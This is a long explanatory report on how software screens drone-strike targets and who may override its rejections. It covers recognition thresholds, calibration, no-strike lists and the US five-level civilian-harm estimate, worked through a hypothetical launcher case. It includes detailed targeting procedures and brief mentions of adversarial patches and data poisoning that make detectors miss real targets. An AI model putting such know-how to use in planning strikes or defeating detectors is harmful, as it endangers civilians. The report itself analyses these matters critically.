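# Automated target assessment in drone strikes and the human power to override its rejections

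## What does it mean for software to reject a target?

Automated target assessment uses software to check, before an attack, whether a proposed target is acceptable. The software may compare a camera image with known types of vehicle, look up a location in a register of protected places, or forecast how many civilians a strike would harm. The software rejects a target when its output is "do not attack" or "cannot confirm". A person may still have the power to go ahead. Most public debate about AI and weapons concerns a human holding back a machine, but this report covers the reverse case, in which a human wants to carry out an attack that the software has rejected.

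In a hypothetical wartime case, a drone crew (a pilot and a sensor operator) is watching a road outside a town. The sensor operator sees a lorry with what looks like a rocket launcher on its bed and proposes it as a target. At headquarters, an analyst runs the video through recognition software, which scores the match with a launcher at 0.58. Scores below the confidence threshold of 0.80 count as unconfirmed, so the screen shows "no". The analyst thinks the score is wrong because a tarpaulin covers half the launcher and a patrol saw rockets fired from this road an hour ago. The legal adviser asks what else the lorry could be. The lorry will reach the first houses in four minutes. The commander can wait for a better view, let the lorry go, or attack anyway.

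### Where the "no" falls in the strike chain

The strike chain, or kill chain, is the sequence from finding a possible target to attacking it and checking the result. For targets that turn up at short notice, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The lorry passed "find" when the crew spotted it. It is now stuck in "fix", where sensors and analysts establish what it is and exactly where. "Track" means keeping it in view, and a crew that loses it usually has to go back a step or two.

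Most of the other possible rejections happen at the fourth step, which is confusingly named "target". Staff check the proposed attack against the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fight), the no-strike list and the limits on civilian harm, and someone approves or refuses it. The fifth step, "engage", covers the order to fire and the shot itself.

The last step, "assess", is a first look at the damage, which is often what "assessment" means in military usage. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which describes a fictional strike in six stages, also puts assessment after the explosion. Target assessment, the check on whether to attack at all, happens several steps earlier.

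The people in the chain vary more than the steps. Under the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in an edition that predates the May 2026 revision, intelligence staff supply the analysis and military lawyers advise on the law and the rules of engagement. The engagement authority, the person with the power to order that particular strike, makes the decision. On a preplanned mission, this is normally the weapon's operator, once the joint commander has approved the plan. For a target that appears mid-mission, the doctrine favours the command post with the best picture of events, and the crew may have to wait for clearance. For some sensitive targets, someone above the joint commander holds the authority.

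Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, describe the same spread in Britain. Ministers and senior officials must make some decisions themselves. In a war with hundreds of strikes a day, however, the researchers expect most decisions to move down to mid-level or even junior commanders, so the same rejection could go to either a minister or a lieutenant.

The rejection could also go to the people who proposed the target. *JP 3-60* notes that a single aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may complete the first five steps alone, with a much shorter approval process. An armed drone is such an aircraft. Fewer people are then involved between the rejection and the shot, and they may be the ones who already believe the lorry is a launcher.

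### Proposing, screening and attacking

Software can do three jobs in this chain, and it matters which one a given system is doing.

Some software proposes targets. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) summarises press reports that Israel's Habsora system cross-references telephone, image and location data and raises an alert when they agree. Other software screens targets, testing those that someone has already put forward, as in the lorry case. Both kinds count as decision support, because at least one human decision still separates the output from any use of force. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it.

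This division between decision support and weapons is common in the literature. Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025) bases its comparison on it, and *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) splits decision support further, into intelligence processing and target nomination. But product names don't follow the division. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that "Maven" is a US programme that includes automated target recognition among much else, while the Maven Smart System is a software platform that draws on that recognition and on many other feeds. The question of whether a human can overrule Maven is therefore unclear until it specifies which part of Maven is meant.

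The distinction also shows that people never see many of the software's rejections. Sari describes target selection as a series of filters that narrow a large pool of candidates. When software does the filtering, the candidates it drops never appear. In the Airwars story, software rates residents from 1 to 10 and classes anyone at seven or above as a member of the opposing army. An analyst then has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating of a man who scored seven. Had he scored six, presumably no analyst would have opened his file. That would also have been a rejection, but nobody could have overridden it, because an override requires a person to see the rejection and still want the target.

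### Five kinds of rejection

A visible "no" can come about in five ways:

1. The software does not recognise the object, or its score falls below the threshold. This is what happened to the lorry.
2. The target is on a no-strike list, a register of places such as hospitals and schools, or it lies inside an area where attacks are forbidden. A database lookup can produce this result without any image recognition.
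3. The collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects, is above the limit for the operation. The target itself may be a perfectly good military one.
4. A general-purpose AI model, of the kind behind chatbots, declines to answer. The refusal may reflect its developer's rules about what the model should help with, and carry no information about the lorry at all.
5. The weapon breaks off its attack in flight.

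The closest public example of the fifth kind, though not a very close one, is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies over an area searching for radars. According to Sari, it compares the emissions it detects with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks the source of any that match, with no further human confirmation. Presumably it does not attack if nothing matches, but that is an inference from its design, and no human proposed the radar as a target in the first place.

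These results might all look like the same red box on a screen, but they call for different responses. The most important difference is between "this is protected", which describes the target, and "cannot tell", which means the evidence doesn't settle what the target is. *JP 3-60* makes a similar distinction for human staff, and neither result leads straight to an attack. Staff discard a detection that turns out to be "not a target" or enter it on the no-strike list, and they keep looking if it is "unknown".

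The commander in the example has a "cannot tell". More evidence could answer it, such as a second camera angle or the patrol's report. If the analyst knows something that the software had no access to, disagreeing with a score of 0.58 may be quite reasonable. (It may also be how people talk themselves into a strike.)

Suppose instead that the lorry had parked at a clinic and the "no" had come from the no-strike list. Someone would have to find out whether the entry was correct, why the clinic was listed, and who had the power to lift the restriction. A sharper picture of the launcher would not settle these questions. The reason for the listing matters because, according to one of the national comments printed with NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016), a place may be listed for policy reasons alone, so attacking it does not always break the law.

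A rejection because the harm estimate is above the limit differs from the others in that the facts may not be in dispute. Under the British practice that Tollast and colleagues describe, staff must quantify and reduce the risk to civilians, and then someone with the right authority must accept the remaining risk. The question is whether this commander has that authority.

### Who can overrule whom

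An override is a human decision to attack a target despite the software's rejection. It is easy to confuse with a stop, which is a human decision to call off an attack, but a person may have the power to do one and not the other.

Whether a person can override a rejection depends on whether it is advisory or binding. The responsible person may set aside an advisory rejection, but the people operating the system cannot set aside a binding one. In a middle case, the rejection binds the crew and its commander but not a higher headquarters, so calling a rejection binding is unclear without saying whom it binds.

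| Arrangement | Whose "yes" is enough to attack | Whose "no" is enough to prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory rejection | The engagement authority's, even after a rejection | The engagement authority's |
| Binding rejection | Nobody's alone: the engagement authority must approve and the software must pass the target | The engagement authority's, or the software's |
| Binding on the local commander, advisory for a higher one | The higher commander's; the local commander's only if the software passes the target | The higher commander's; the software's, unless the higher commander sets it aside |
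| Autonomous weapon under human supervision | The software's, once a person has activated the weapon | The supervisor's, or the software's if nothing matches |

Public doctrine suggests that most rejections by decision-support software are advisory. Under *JP 3-60*, the commander can approve, reject or modify the list of targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Burgos-Herrera, speaking for a team that supplies such tools, says the AI informs the people who decide and does not decide for them. These statements describe the role of humans in general, and don't establish what happens in any particular system when an operator tries to continue after the software rejects a target.

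The most familiar terms for human control are of little help here. In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into three classes, quoted in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026). With a human "in the loop", the robot can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", it acts under the oversight of an operator who can override its actions. With a human "out of the loop", it acts without any human input. In the second definition, "override" means that a human stops the machine.

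A human is "in the loop" if an attack requires their approval. The term doesn't specify whether that approval is sufficient for an attack when software has rejected the target. A commander is in the loop whether the rejection is advisory or binding, even if a binding rejection prevents the weapon from releasing. A human is "on the loop" if they can prevent an attack, but this term doesn't specify what effect their approval has.

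DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, makes the broader complaint that the label depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, and on it if the loop covers only speed and following distance. Likewise, an analyst who checks every recognition score in a strike is in one loop but may have no say in the decision to fire. DiNapoli would drop the labels and ask how much control humans keep over the process, and at which stages. That seems the better starting point for overrides, though one would still have to ask separately about the power to attack and the power to refrain.

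### What the law requires and what is public

Three principles of the law of armed conflict apply to any such strike:

- Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
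- Precautions are the feasible steps that those who plan or decide on an attack must take to verify the target and to spare civilians.

Sari points out that proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, so verification has to come first. A low estimate of civilian harm would therefore not make up for a failure to confirm that the lorry is a military objective.

Very little is public about rejections in systems that armed forces use. The steps of the strike chain, the lists and the rules for delegating authority are documented, at least for the United States and NATO. How a software rejection fits into them must mostly be inferred, because the six steps in *JP 3-60* name the checks but not which of them software performs. The more detailed US manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution. The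 US Air Force has since added requirements on civilian harm to its own doctrine, which its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) announces in a single sentence.

Tollast and colleagues found a "dearth of detailed public data" on whether the checks in recent digital targeting were sufficient. Militaries can build civilian-protection tools into their targeting software, but the researchers could not establish whether or when militaries use them. It is unknown how often software rejects a target that a commander wants, and how often the commander attacks anyway.

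## How does software recognise a target, and when does it say no?

Recognition software labels parts of an image and gives each label a number. The lorry's number was 0.58, which counted as a "no" only because someone had earlier set the threshold at 0.80.

### From an image to a score

A typical system works through five steps:

1. A sensor, such as a video camera, a thermal camera or a radar, produces an image. With drone video this is usually a single frame.
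2. The software looks for regions that might contain an object and draws a box around each one (detection).
3. It compares the contents of each box with the classes it learned from labelled training images, such as "tank" or "launcher", and gives each class a raw number (classification). Many current models do steps 2 and 3 in a single pass.
4. It converts the raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1.
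5. It compares the best score with the threshold.

For step 4, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a design proposal from the US Army War College, describe the usual function, softmax. If *z* is a class's raw number, then:

score of a class = e^*z* ÷ (the sum of e^*z* over all classes)

Suppose the lorry's raw numbers are 2.0 for "launcher", 1.5 for "cargo lorry" and −0.1 for "tank". Softmax turns them into 0.58, 0.35 and 0.07.

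These scores add up to 1 whatever is in the picture. If no training image showed a mobile drilling rig, a rig on the road still gets a full set of scores, and "launcher" may well come out on top. (Some detectors score each class separately, but they can also give high scores to unfamiliar objects.)

A score may also change from one frame to the next. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview by Hendrix (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson said that the first Maven algorithms in Somalia judged each video frame separately. Detections flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using them. A lorry that scores 0.58 in one frame might score 0.83 a second later, so a rejection can depend on which frame the analyst submits or how the software averages several.

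### Why 0.8 need not mean 80%

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so about 80% of objects that score about 0.8 should be correctly labelled. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee this. Lowrance and colleagues treat the output as a probability, which is convenient for their design, but that assumption needs to be checked against images whose contents are known.

A program's confidence can be much higher than its accuracy. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported in 2021 on an experimental program for recognising missiles. It did well under the original test conditions but failed when the sensor's angle and the number of missiles changed. Its confidence was about 90%, but its success rate was about 25%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training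 data. Software that rejects scores below 0.80 would still accept wrong answers that score 0.90.

Developers can correct the scores by running the software on test images, grouping the results by score and changing each group's score to match how often the software was right. The correction holds only for images that resemble the test images. Scores can also be too low. The analyst's objection in the example, that a tarpaulin is lowering the lorry's score, is a claim about calibration. Someone could check it against earlier images of covered launchers, if the unit has kept any.

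### What moving the threshold does

Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the road, 200 of them launchers and 800 civilian lorries. The numbers in this example are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Threshold | Launchers passed | Launchers rejected | Civilian lorries passed | Civilian lorries rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 180 | 20 | 80 | 720 |
| 0.80 | 140 | 60 | 16 | 784 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 120 | 4 | 796 |

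Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 rejects 64 more civilian lorries, but also 40 more launchers. Raising it again to 0.95 rejects only 12 more civilian lorries and another 60 launchers. No setting reduces one kind of error without adding to the other, which would require better software or a better picture.

The lorry in the example falls between the first two rows. In this invented traffic, 104 vehicles score between 0.50 and 0.80, and 40 of them (38%) are launchers. Read as a probability, the lorry's score of 0.58 would therefore overstate the case for attacking, partly because civilian lorries are much more common than launchers on this road.

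If the commander had lowered the threshold to 0.50 the night before, the lorry would have come up as a "yes", and there would have been no rejection to override or for the legal adviser to ask about. Lowering the threshold is in effect an override in advance. It is broader than overriding a single "no" because it applies to all 104 vehicles in that band, including 64 civilian lorries that nobody has yet looked at. Likewise, whoever chose 0.80 decided in advance to reject 60 launchers.

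Commanders can have good reasons to change the setting. Lowrance and colleagues think a commander whose troops are about to be overrun in open country may reasonably accept more risk than one in a dense city. They doubt that commanders could translate that judgement into a confidence threshold, so they propose a dial for risk tolerance. A controller would use the dial and the confidence score to decide how many stages of the targeting process a person has to check. A person would still make the final decision to fire at every dial setting.

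In that design, analysts take a closer look at detections with low scores. A threshold that is too high sends them more detections than they can review, but setting it too low lets misidentified objects through to the next stage. CSIS mentions that people validate the AI's labels in the Maven Smart System, but does not say who sets the thresholds for those labels.

### Combining several sources

In *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, a 2026 paper mainly about ethics, Wilson and Donnelly describe drones that combine visual, infrared, acoustic and radar data into one probability score and lock on when it passes a preset threshold. Data from a second sensor can therefore raise a score that was too low for the drone to lock on.

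A simple way to merge scores is to multiply odds. A score of 0.58, taken as a probability, means odds of about 1.4 to 1 that the lorry is a launcher. Suppose a thermal camera picks up a heat pattern that is three times as common among launchers as among civilian lorries. The odds rise to about 4.1 to 1, a probability of 0.81, and the lorry passes.

That result assumes that the 0.58 is calibrated and that the two sensors make their mistakes independently. If the tarpaulin distorts both the outline and the heat pattern, the calculation counts the same misleading evidence twice. The patrol's report of rockets, which is probably the best evidence in the case, affects the score only if the software can take it as input.

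"Fusion" is also used more loosely to mean displaying data from many sources together. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The platform shows them on one map, where people can weigh them against each other. This leaves more of the disagreement between sources visible than combining them into a single number would.

### "No match" and "protected"

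A classifier can only output the classes its developers gave it. If these are "tank", "launcher" and "lorry", it will probably label an ambulance as a lorry, perhaps with a high score, or give it a low score for every class. In neither case has it identified the vehicle as an ambulance. To make that possible, the developers would need to train it on labelled images of ambulances or of protective emblems such as the red cross and red crescent, and test whether it finds them. Even then, a failure to find an emblem would prove little, since the emblem might be muddy or on the far side of the vehicle.

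Several public research projects have no such class:

- *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) sorts vehicles in drone video into heavily armoured, lightly armoured or unarmoured, and trucks.
- *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of attacks on military object detectors, uses a dataset of 1,456 images with three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank.
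- Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, merged all vehicles into one class. One of the civilian training sets had a label for ambulances, and it went into "vehicle" with the rest.

The merger was reasonable for that study, which tested whether models trained on civilian pictures could find military objects at all. Liezenga and colleagues note that a human would still have to judge whether a detected vehicle or person was a threat. There was also only one class for people, "person", which cannot separate someone fighting from someone wounded or surrendering. These are research projects, so they are weak evidence of what armed forces' own software can recognise.

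Emblems are even harder to recognise when they appear small in the image. In the same study, no model exceeded 10% on a strict accuracy measure for objects seen from the air that were smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels. The cross on the roof of a vehicle that size covers only a handful of pixels.

Detecting a vehicle doesn't establish that it is military either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which US forces attacked a vehicle that Maven had detected and people had missed. A survivor says he and the two men killed were labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected this claim.

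Maven marks protected places on its map. DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, describes potential targets outlined in yellow, and schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. The blue outlines presumably come from stored locations rather than from software recognising a hospital in the image. The Pentagon has since claimed to have added a "civilian environment layer" and an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, point out that nobody has independently verified these claims, and that faster validation is not necessarily accurate.

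### How often is the software right?

The most quoted figure for a system in use is that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, March 2026) repeats this figure and also gives a rate below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. It credits a 2024 Bloomberg report, so the tests took place in 2024 or earlier. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, the human analysts were working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

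No newer overall figure seems to be public. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it is referring to how quickly a small staff can process targets, and it gives no recognition rate. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a magazine review of Manson's book on Project Maven, mentions that the software was still producing ten wrong detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. This figure cannot replace the 60% because it is a count of false alarms.

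It is also unclear what happened in the other 40% of cases. If the software missed those objects or scored them too low, it wrongly rejected them, and an override might correct such errors. If it mislabelled them, some may have been false approvals. A commander therefore can't judge from a single accuracy figure how far to trust a rejection.

More recent studies describe their tests better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested a general-purpose image model on 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model, which had no special training for the task, classified 81% correctly in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third. The paper attributes the variation to video quality. People had already marked where the vehicles were, so the test did not measure whether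 the model could find them.

Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of detection models on 3,316 frames of unpublished military footage from France and Norway. The best model reached an average precision of about 30%. Average precision summarises, over all possible thresholds, how many objects a model finds and how many false alarms come with them, so the figure doesn't mean the model was right 30% of the time. A detection counts only if its box fits the object well enough, and some scores were low because a model's box left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a tank is there. The developers had trained these models on civilian images, so software trained on military footage should do better. The researchers conclude that such training remains crucial.

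### Snow, jungle and deliberate deception

Much of the variation comes from how closely the scene resembles the training images. Lowrance and colleagues note that a classifier trained on exposed targets in summer is likely to fail on half-hidden ones in winter. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that in early 2022 Maven was not adapted to the snow or tanks in Ukraine, and that US staff pressed companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground. Night is another gap. For *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) worked on thermal and night-time images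 because the drone dataset they started from left out many real-world conditions.

Alblas and colleagues are trying to find such weaknesses before a mission. Their method groups test images by surroundings and has a language model describe what each group has in common, so a user could learn, for instance, that a classifier does badly in snow. On military images, the descriptions overlapped too much for the method to run without human checking. Something like it would still help a commander more than one overall accuracy rate, because the commander needs to know whether the software works in the location and weather of the mission.

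Enemies also hide targets on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Wilson and Donnelly describe adversarial patches, printed patterns that can stop software from detecting a tank or make it classify the tank as a civilian vehicle. An attacker with access to the training data may not need a patch, because they can tamper with the training images so that the finished model makes particular mistakes. *AutoDetect* studies this kind of attack, called poisoning.

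Camouflage and patches both work by making the software reject real targets, so a crew that can plainly see a tank under the pattern has good reason to distrust the rejection. But from a few thousand metres up, a civilian lorry with an odd load can look much like a disguised launcher, and the score alone won't show which it is.

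## Who can clear a strike stopped by a no-strike list or a civilian-harm estimate?

Under US rules for no-strike lists and civilian-harm estimates, which predate the current generation of AI, a rejection usually sends the decision to someone more senior and seldom forbids the strike outright. By contrast, there seems to be no public rule on who may set aside a low recognition score.

The fullest public version of the rules is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that applies to all US military services and regional commands. A later version is classified, so some details may have changed since 2015. The rules cover drones. In a letter reproduced in Manes (2010), a Defense Department lawyer wrote that the military generally treats weapons fired by drones the same as those fired by other aircraft.

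### How a place gets onto the no-strike list

The instruction divides protected places into two categories. The more sensitive one includes hospitals and clinics, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, prisons, dams, and plants that could release toxic chemicals. The less sensitive one includes housing, markets, stadiums, power stations, and food stores.

A place gets onto the list in four steps:

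1. An intelligence agency, a military unit, an ally or another government department nominates it, giving its location, outline and function.
2. The intelligence office responsible for that type of site checks the nomination and enters it in a national database, with a code for its function. The code for a medical clinic is 43420.
3. Software searches the database for the protected codes in a given country and produces a draft list.
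4. The combatant commander, the senior officer responsible for a region such as the Middle East, approves the list.

A command may also add a place to the no-strike list before anyone has verified it, if the place might be at risk, so it is easier to add a place than to remove one.

Everything on the separate restricted target list is a valid military target, but with conditions attached, such as a ban on cluster bombs or a duty to consult a particular agency first. *JP 3-60* gives the example of mobile phone towers that the enemy uses but US forces also need for their own calls. The headquarters that set a restriction can lift it without changing the target's status. Before forces can attack a place on the no-strike list, someone must decide that it is no longer protected.

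### How a place loses its protection

A school that the enemy uses to store weapons can become a lawful target. Under the normal procedure, analysts add a second, "hostile" function code to its database record. The command then moves the school from the no-strike list to a target list and records the time and the reason. Unless a higher authority has arranged otherwise, only the combatant commander or a designated representative may make this change. For hospitals, the instruction also cites the Geneva Convention's requirement to give a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time limit.

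Forces may attack a listed place before anyone has updated the lists if intelligence confirms its military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from it. Their authority then comes from the existing rules of engagement, including the right of self-defence, unless the Secretary of Defense has expressly limited it. A rejection that normally binds everyone below the combatant commander can therefore become advisory within minutes for a much more junior officer, who may also judge whether the intelligence is good enough.

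The President or the Secretary of Defense can change the protected categories for a whole operation. Like lowering a confidence threshold, this prevents rejections, and it affects every place in the changed category.

### The five levels of the harm estimate

Most strikes near a protected place are aimed at something else. In those cases, the US method uses up to five levels of assessment to estimate how much harm an attack on a lawful target would do to its surroundings.

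At each of the first four levels, an analyst looks up a hazard radius for the weapon, draws it around the target and checks for civilian objects inside. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the method supports an attack with the weapons considered at that level. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where the choice of weapon is narrower and the radius usually smaller. For guided weapons, the levels are:

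| Level | Question | Main inputs | What a "low" allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Is anything civilian within range of any conventional weapon? | The target's identity and function, recent imagery, the largest radius, toxic and flood hazards | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Would it be enough to use only guided weapons? | The largest radius for guided weapons | Most guided weapons of the type assessed |
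| 3 | Would a particular warhead and fuze be enough? | The radius for that warhead, the distance to the nearest civilian object | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | Would an explosion below ground or inside the target protect people in nearby buildings? | Building types and distances, a delayed fuze | That warhead with the delayed fuze |
| 5 | How many civilians would the attack kill or injure? | Floor area, expected occupants, the share of each building affected | An attack within the casualty limit, sometimes only at certain hours |

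People can still be hurt in a strike rated "low". At levels 1 to 3, the radius is set so that a person standing in the open beyond it has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors and limits the expected structural damage to less than 1%. If an outdoor site such as a market lies within the level 3 radius, the strike must go to level 5. Any strike on a target that also serves civilians, such as a power station that supplies both an army and a town, must go to level 5 too.

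At level 5, the analyst calculates for each affected building:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on how close the building is to the explosion. The analyst adds up the figures for all the buildings, includes any known human shields whom the enemy has forced or tricked into being there, and rounds up. The analyst calculates separate totals for day, night and special events such as religious holidays.

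The process stops at level 1 if nobody has positively identified the target, or if nobody has confirmed that it is a valid military target under the rules of engagement. The method has no procedure for a senior officer to accept either problem as a risk. This is probably the most important check, because most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification, according to a footnote in the instruction.

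The harm analyst only confirms that someone else has identified the target, by whatever standard the regional command has set. If the commander in the lorry case decided that the patrol's report was sufficient identification, the estimate could start, and it would not include the recognition score of 0.58.

Software searches the database, displays protected places as a map overlay, draws the radii, works out whether walls would shield a building, and models toxic plumes. According to Defense Daily, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine has automated more of the process. But the method also works with printed tables, and people still decide what a building is used for and how many occupants to assume. A "high" estimate is mostly arithmetic on those human judgements, so a commander who disagrees with it can ask which input is wrong, which is much harder to do with a recognition score.

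### What happens after a "high"

Only level 5 can end in a final rating of "high". Under the 2015 rules, a strike received this rating when its casualty estimate exceeded a limit set for the operation. It then needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated that power. The rejection was therefore binding on the local commander but advisory for the higher authority. If the higher authority approved the strike, it overrode the rejection, even though everyone had followed the procedure.

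The instruction makes fairly clear that the estimate is meant to inform commanders. It should not be the sole reason to delay an attack on a legal military target, and other considerations, such as the risk to friendly troops, may outweigh it. It does not limit self-defence. *JP 3-60* treats intelligence agencies' doubts about a target the same way, stating that their responses "do not restrict a commander's authority to engage a target".

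Escalation has some advantages over letting the local commander decide. It brings in someone less invested in the strike, and the delay may give staff time to find a better weapon or a better time to strike. How much it protects civilians depends on whether the senior person really reconsiders the case.

### The casualty cut-off value

Until 2018, the limit at level 5 was a number called the non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value. Defense Daily traced the number's history in an article published while Lloyd Austin was defense secretary. In October 2001, an armed drone over Afghanistan was following a man whom its operators had identified as the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. A military lawyer objected that the four people around the man might be civilians, and the man drove away. Peter Gersten, who ran the drone operations cell, maintains that the four were bodyguards.

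Some months later, US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. By Gersten's account, the aim was to stop lawyers from holding up such strikes. If the limit was six and four people were near the target, the commander could go ahead. The limit therefore also gave the commander permission to accept four civilian deaths without asking anyone more senior.

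The number varied with the war and the target. It was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, but Gersten puts it at 30 for Osama bin Laden.

Gersten also says that in 2015 and 2016, when he was a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, he sometimes phoned Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a higher limit of about 15. "100 times out of 100", he says, Austin told him to do what he thought best. This is one officer's recollection, and he may have called only when he had a strong case. If it is accurate, though, Austin left the decision to Gersten each time instead of making his own judgment.

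The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it had dropped the cut-off because it was neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, disagreed, arguing that civilian harm falls when senior leaders tell commanders the limit is one or five. Marc Garlasco, who had worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion, thought the cut-off served little purpose because nobody compared the forecasts with actual deaths. Both could be right, since a low limit may restrain commanders even if the forecasts are poor, because they learn from it what their superiors will tolerate.

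When the article was published, officials were discussing whether to bring back the cut-off or replace it with something non-numerical. The public does not know whether the classified rules now contain a similar limit, or whether the orders for a particular operation set one.

The level of approval a strike needs can also change even if its civilian-harm estimate stays the same. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel on changes under the Trump administration, including a lower authorisation level for lethal force and broader categories of targets. If the lower level applies to strikes with a high estimate, a more junior person can now decide whether to override the same rejection.

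### A launcher parked near a clinic

Suppose the lorry has stopped 30 metres from a clinic at eleven in the morning, and a second camera has shown the launcher clearly. The figures below are invented, because the US military keeps the real radii on a classified network. Under the 2015 rules, the case would go roughly as follows:

1. **Proposal.** The drone crew proposes the lorry. Staff confirm the identification and check that the rules of engagement allow an attack on a rocket launcher.
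2. **No-strike check.** The clinic is on the list and the lorry is not. The clinic's listing doesn't protect the lorry, but the estimate must include the clinic.
3. **Levels 1 and 2.** The radius is 600 metres for any conventional weapon and 300 metres for any guided one. The clinic is inside both, so the estimate is high.
4. **Level 3.** The available guided bomb has a radius of 70 metres, even with a delayed fuze. High again.
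5. **Level 4.** If the bomb explodes below ground, the radius for a brick building is 40 metres. Still high.
6. **Level 5.** The clinic has 6,000 square feet of floor space, and half of it counts as affected. Because the building is in the outer half of the radius, the casualty factor is 0.25. With 16 people per 1,000 square feet by day, the estimate is 3 × 16 × 0.25 = 12 casualties. With 4 per 1,000 at night, it is 3.

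If the cut-off value is 5, the result is "low", with the restriction "night attack only". The engagement authority could wait for darkness, or ask for a smaller bomb with a level 4 radius of, say, 25 metres, which would not reach the clinic. Attacking at eleven in the morning with the original bomb would exceed the cut-off, so the request would go to the Secretary of Defense, the President, or whichever commander held the delegated power. That person could approve it after judging that 12 casualties would not be excessive. If there is no cut-off value, the orders for the operation determine who has final authority, and those orders may not be public.

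If fighters were shooting at a patrol from the clinic's roof, the exception for troops under fire would apply, and the patrol's commander would not have to wait for anyone to amend the no-strike list.

The lorry is still moving and is four minutes from the first houses, so certified analysts might not have time to do a full estimate. The aircrew or a controller on the ground could make a "field" estimate instead, normally by voice and without level 4. For a moving target, staff can draw the radius as a circle around each house along the route. The estimate is low if they are reasonably confident that the lorry will be outside all the circles when the weapon explodes.

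This puts the two kinds of rejection in conflict. The recognition score is a reason to wait for a better view, but every minute of waiting brings the lorry closer to the houses. A commander might therefore feel pressure to override the "cannot tell" rejection now to avoid a "too much harm" rejection later, although letting the lorry go would avoid both problems.

### France and NATO

Other published procedures suggest a similar approach in less detail. The French armed forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014) presents its estimation method as a tool to support decisions, not as a restrictive framework, so a rejection under it seems to be advisory.

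NATO's 2016 doctrine calls for particular care with targets near places on the no-strike list, which implies that attacks on such targets are possible. The United States entered a reservation to that paragraph, arguing that the duty to limit collateral damage comes from the principle of proportionality, not from distinction.

### What the estimate leaves out

A rejection, or the lack of one, is only as reliable as the information behind it. Under the 2015 instruction, the imagery for an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, and a commander can extend this to 180 days if there is no sign of change, but a clinic can open in much less time. Newer information may also fail to reach the people who need it. Recently Heard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* cites defence officials who say that US intelligence that a building in Minab, Iran, had been converted into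 a school never reached the planners of the strike that hit it.

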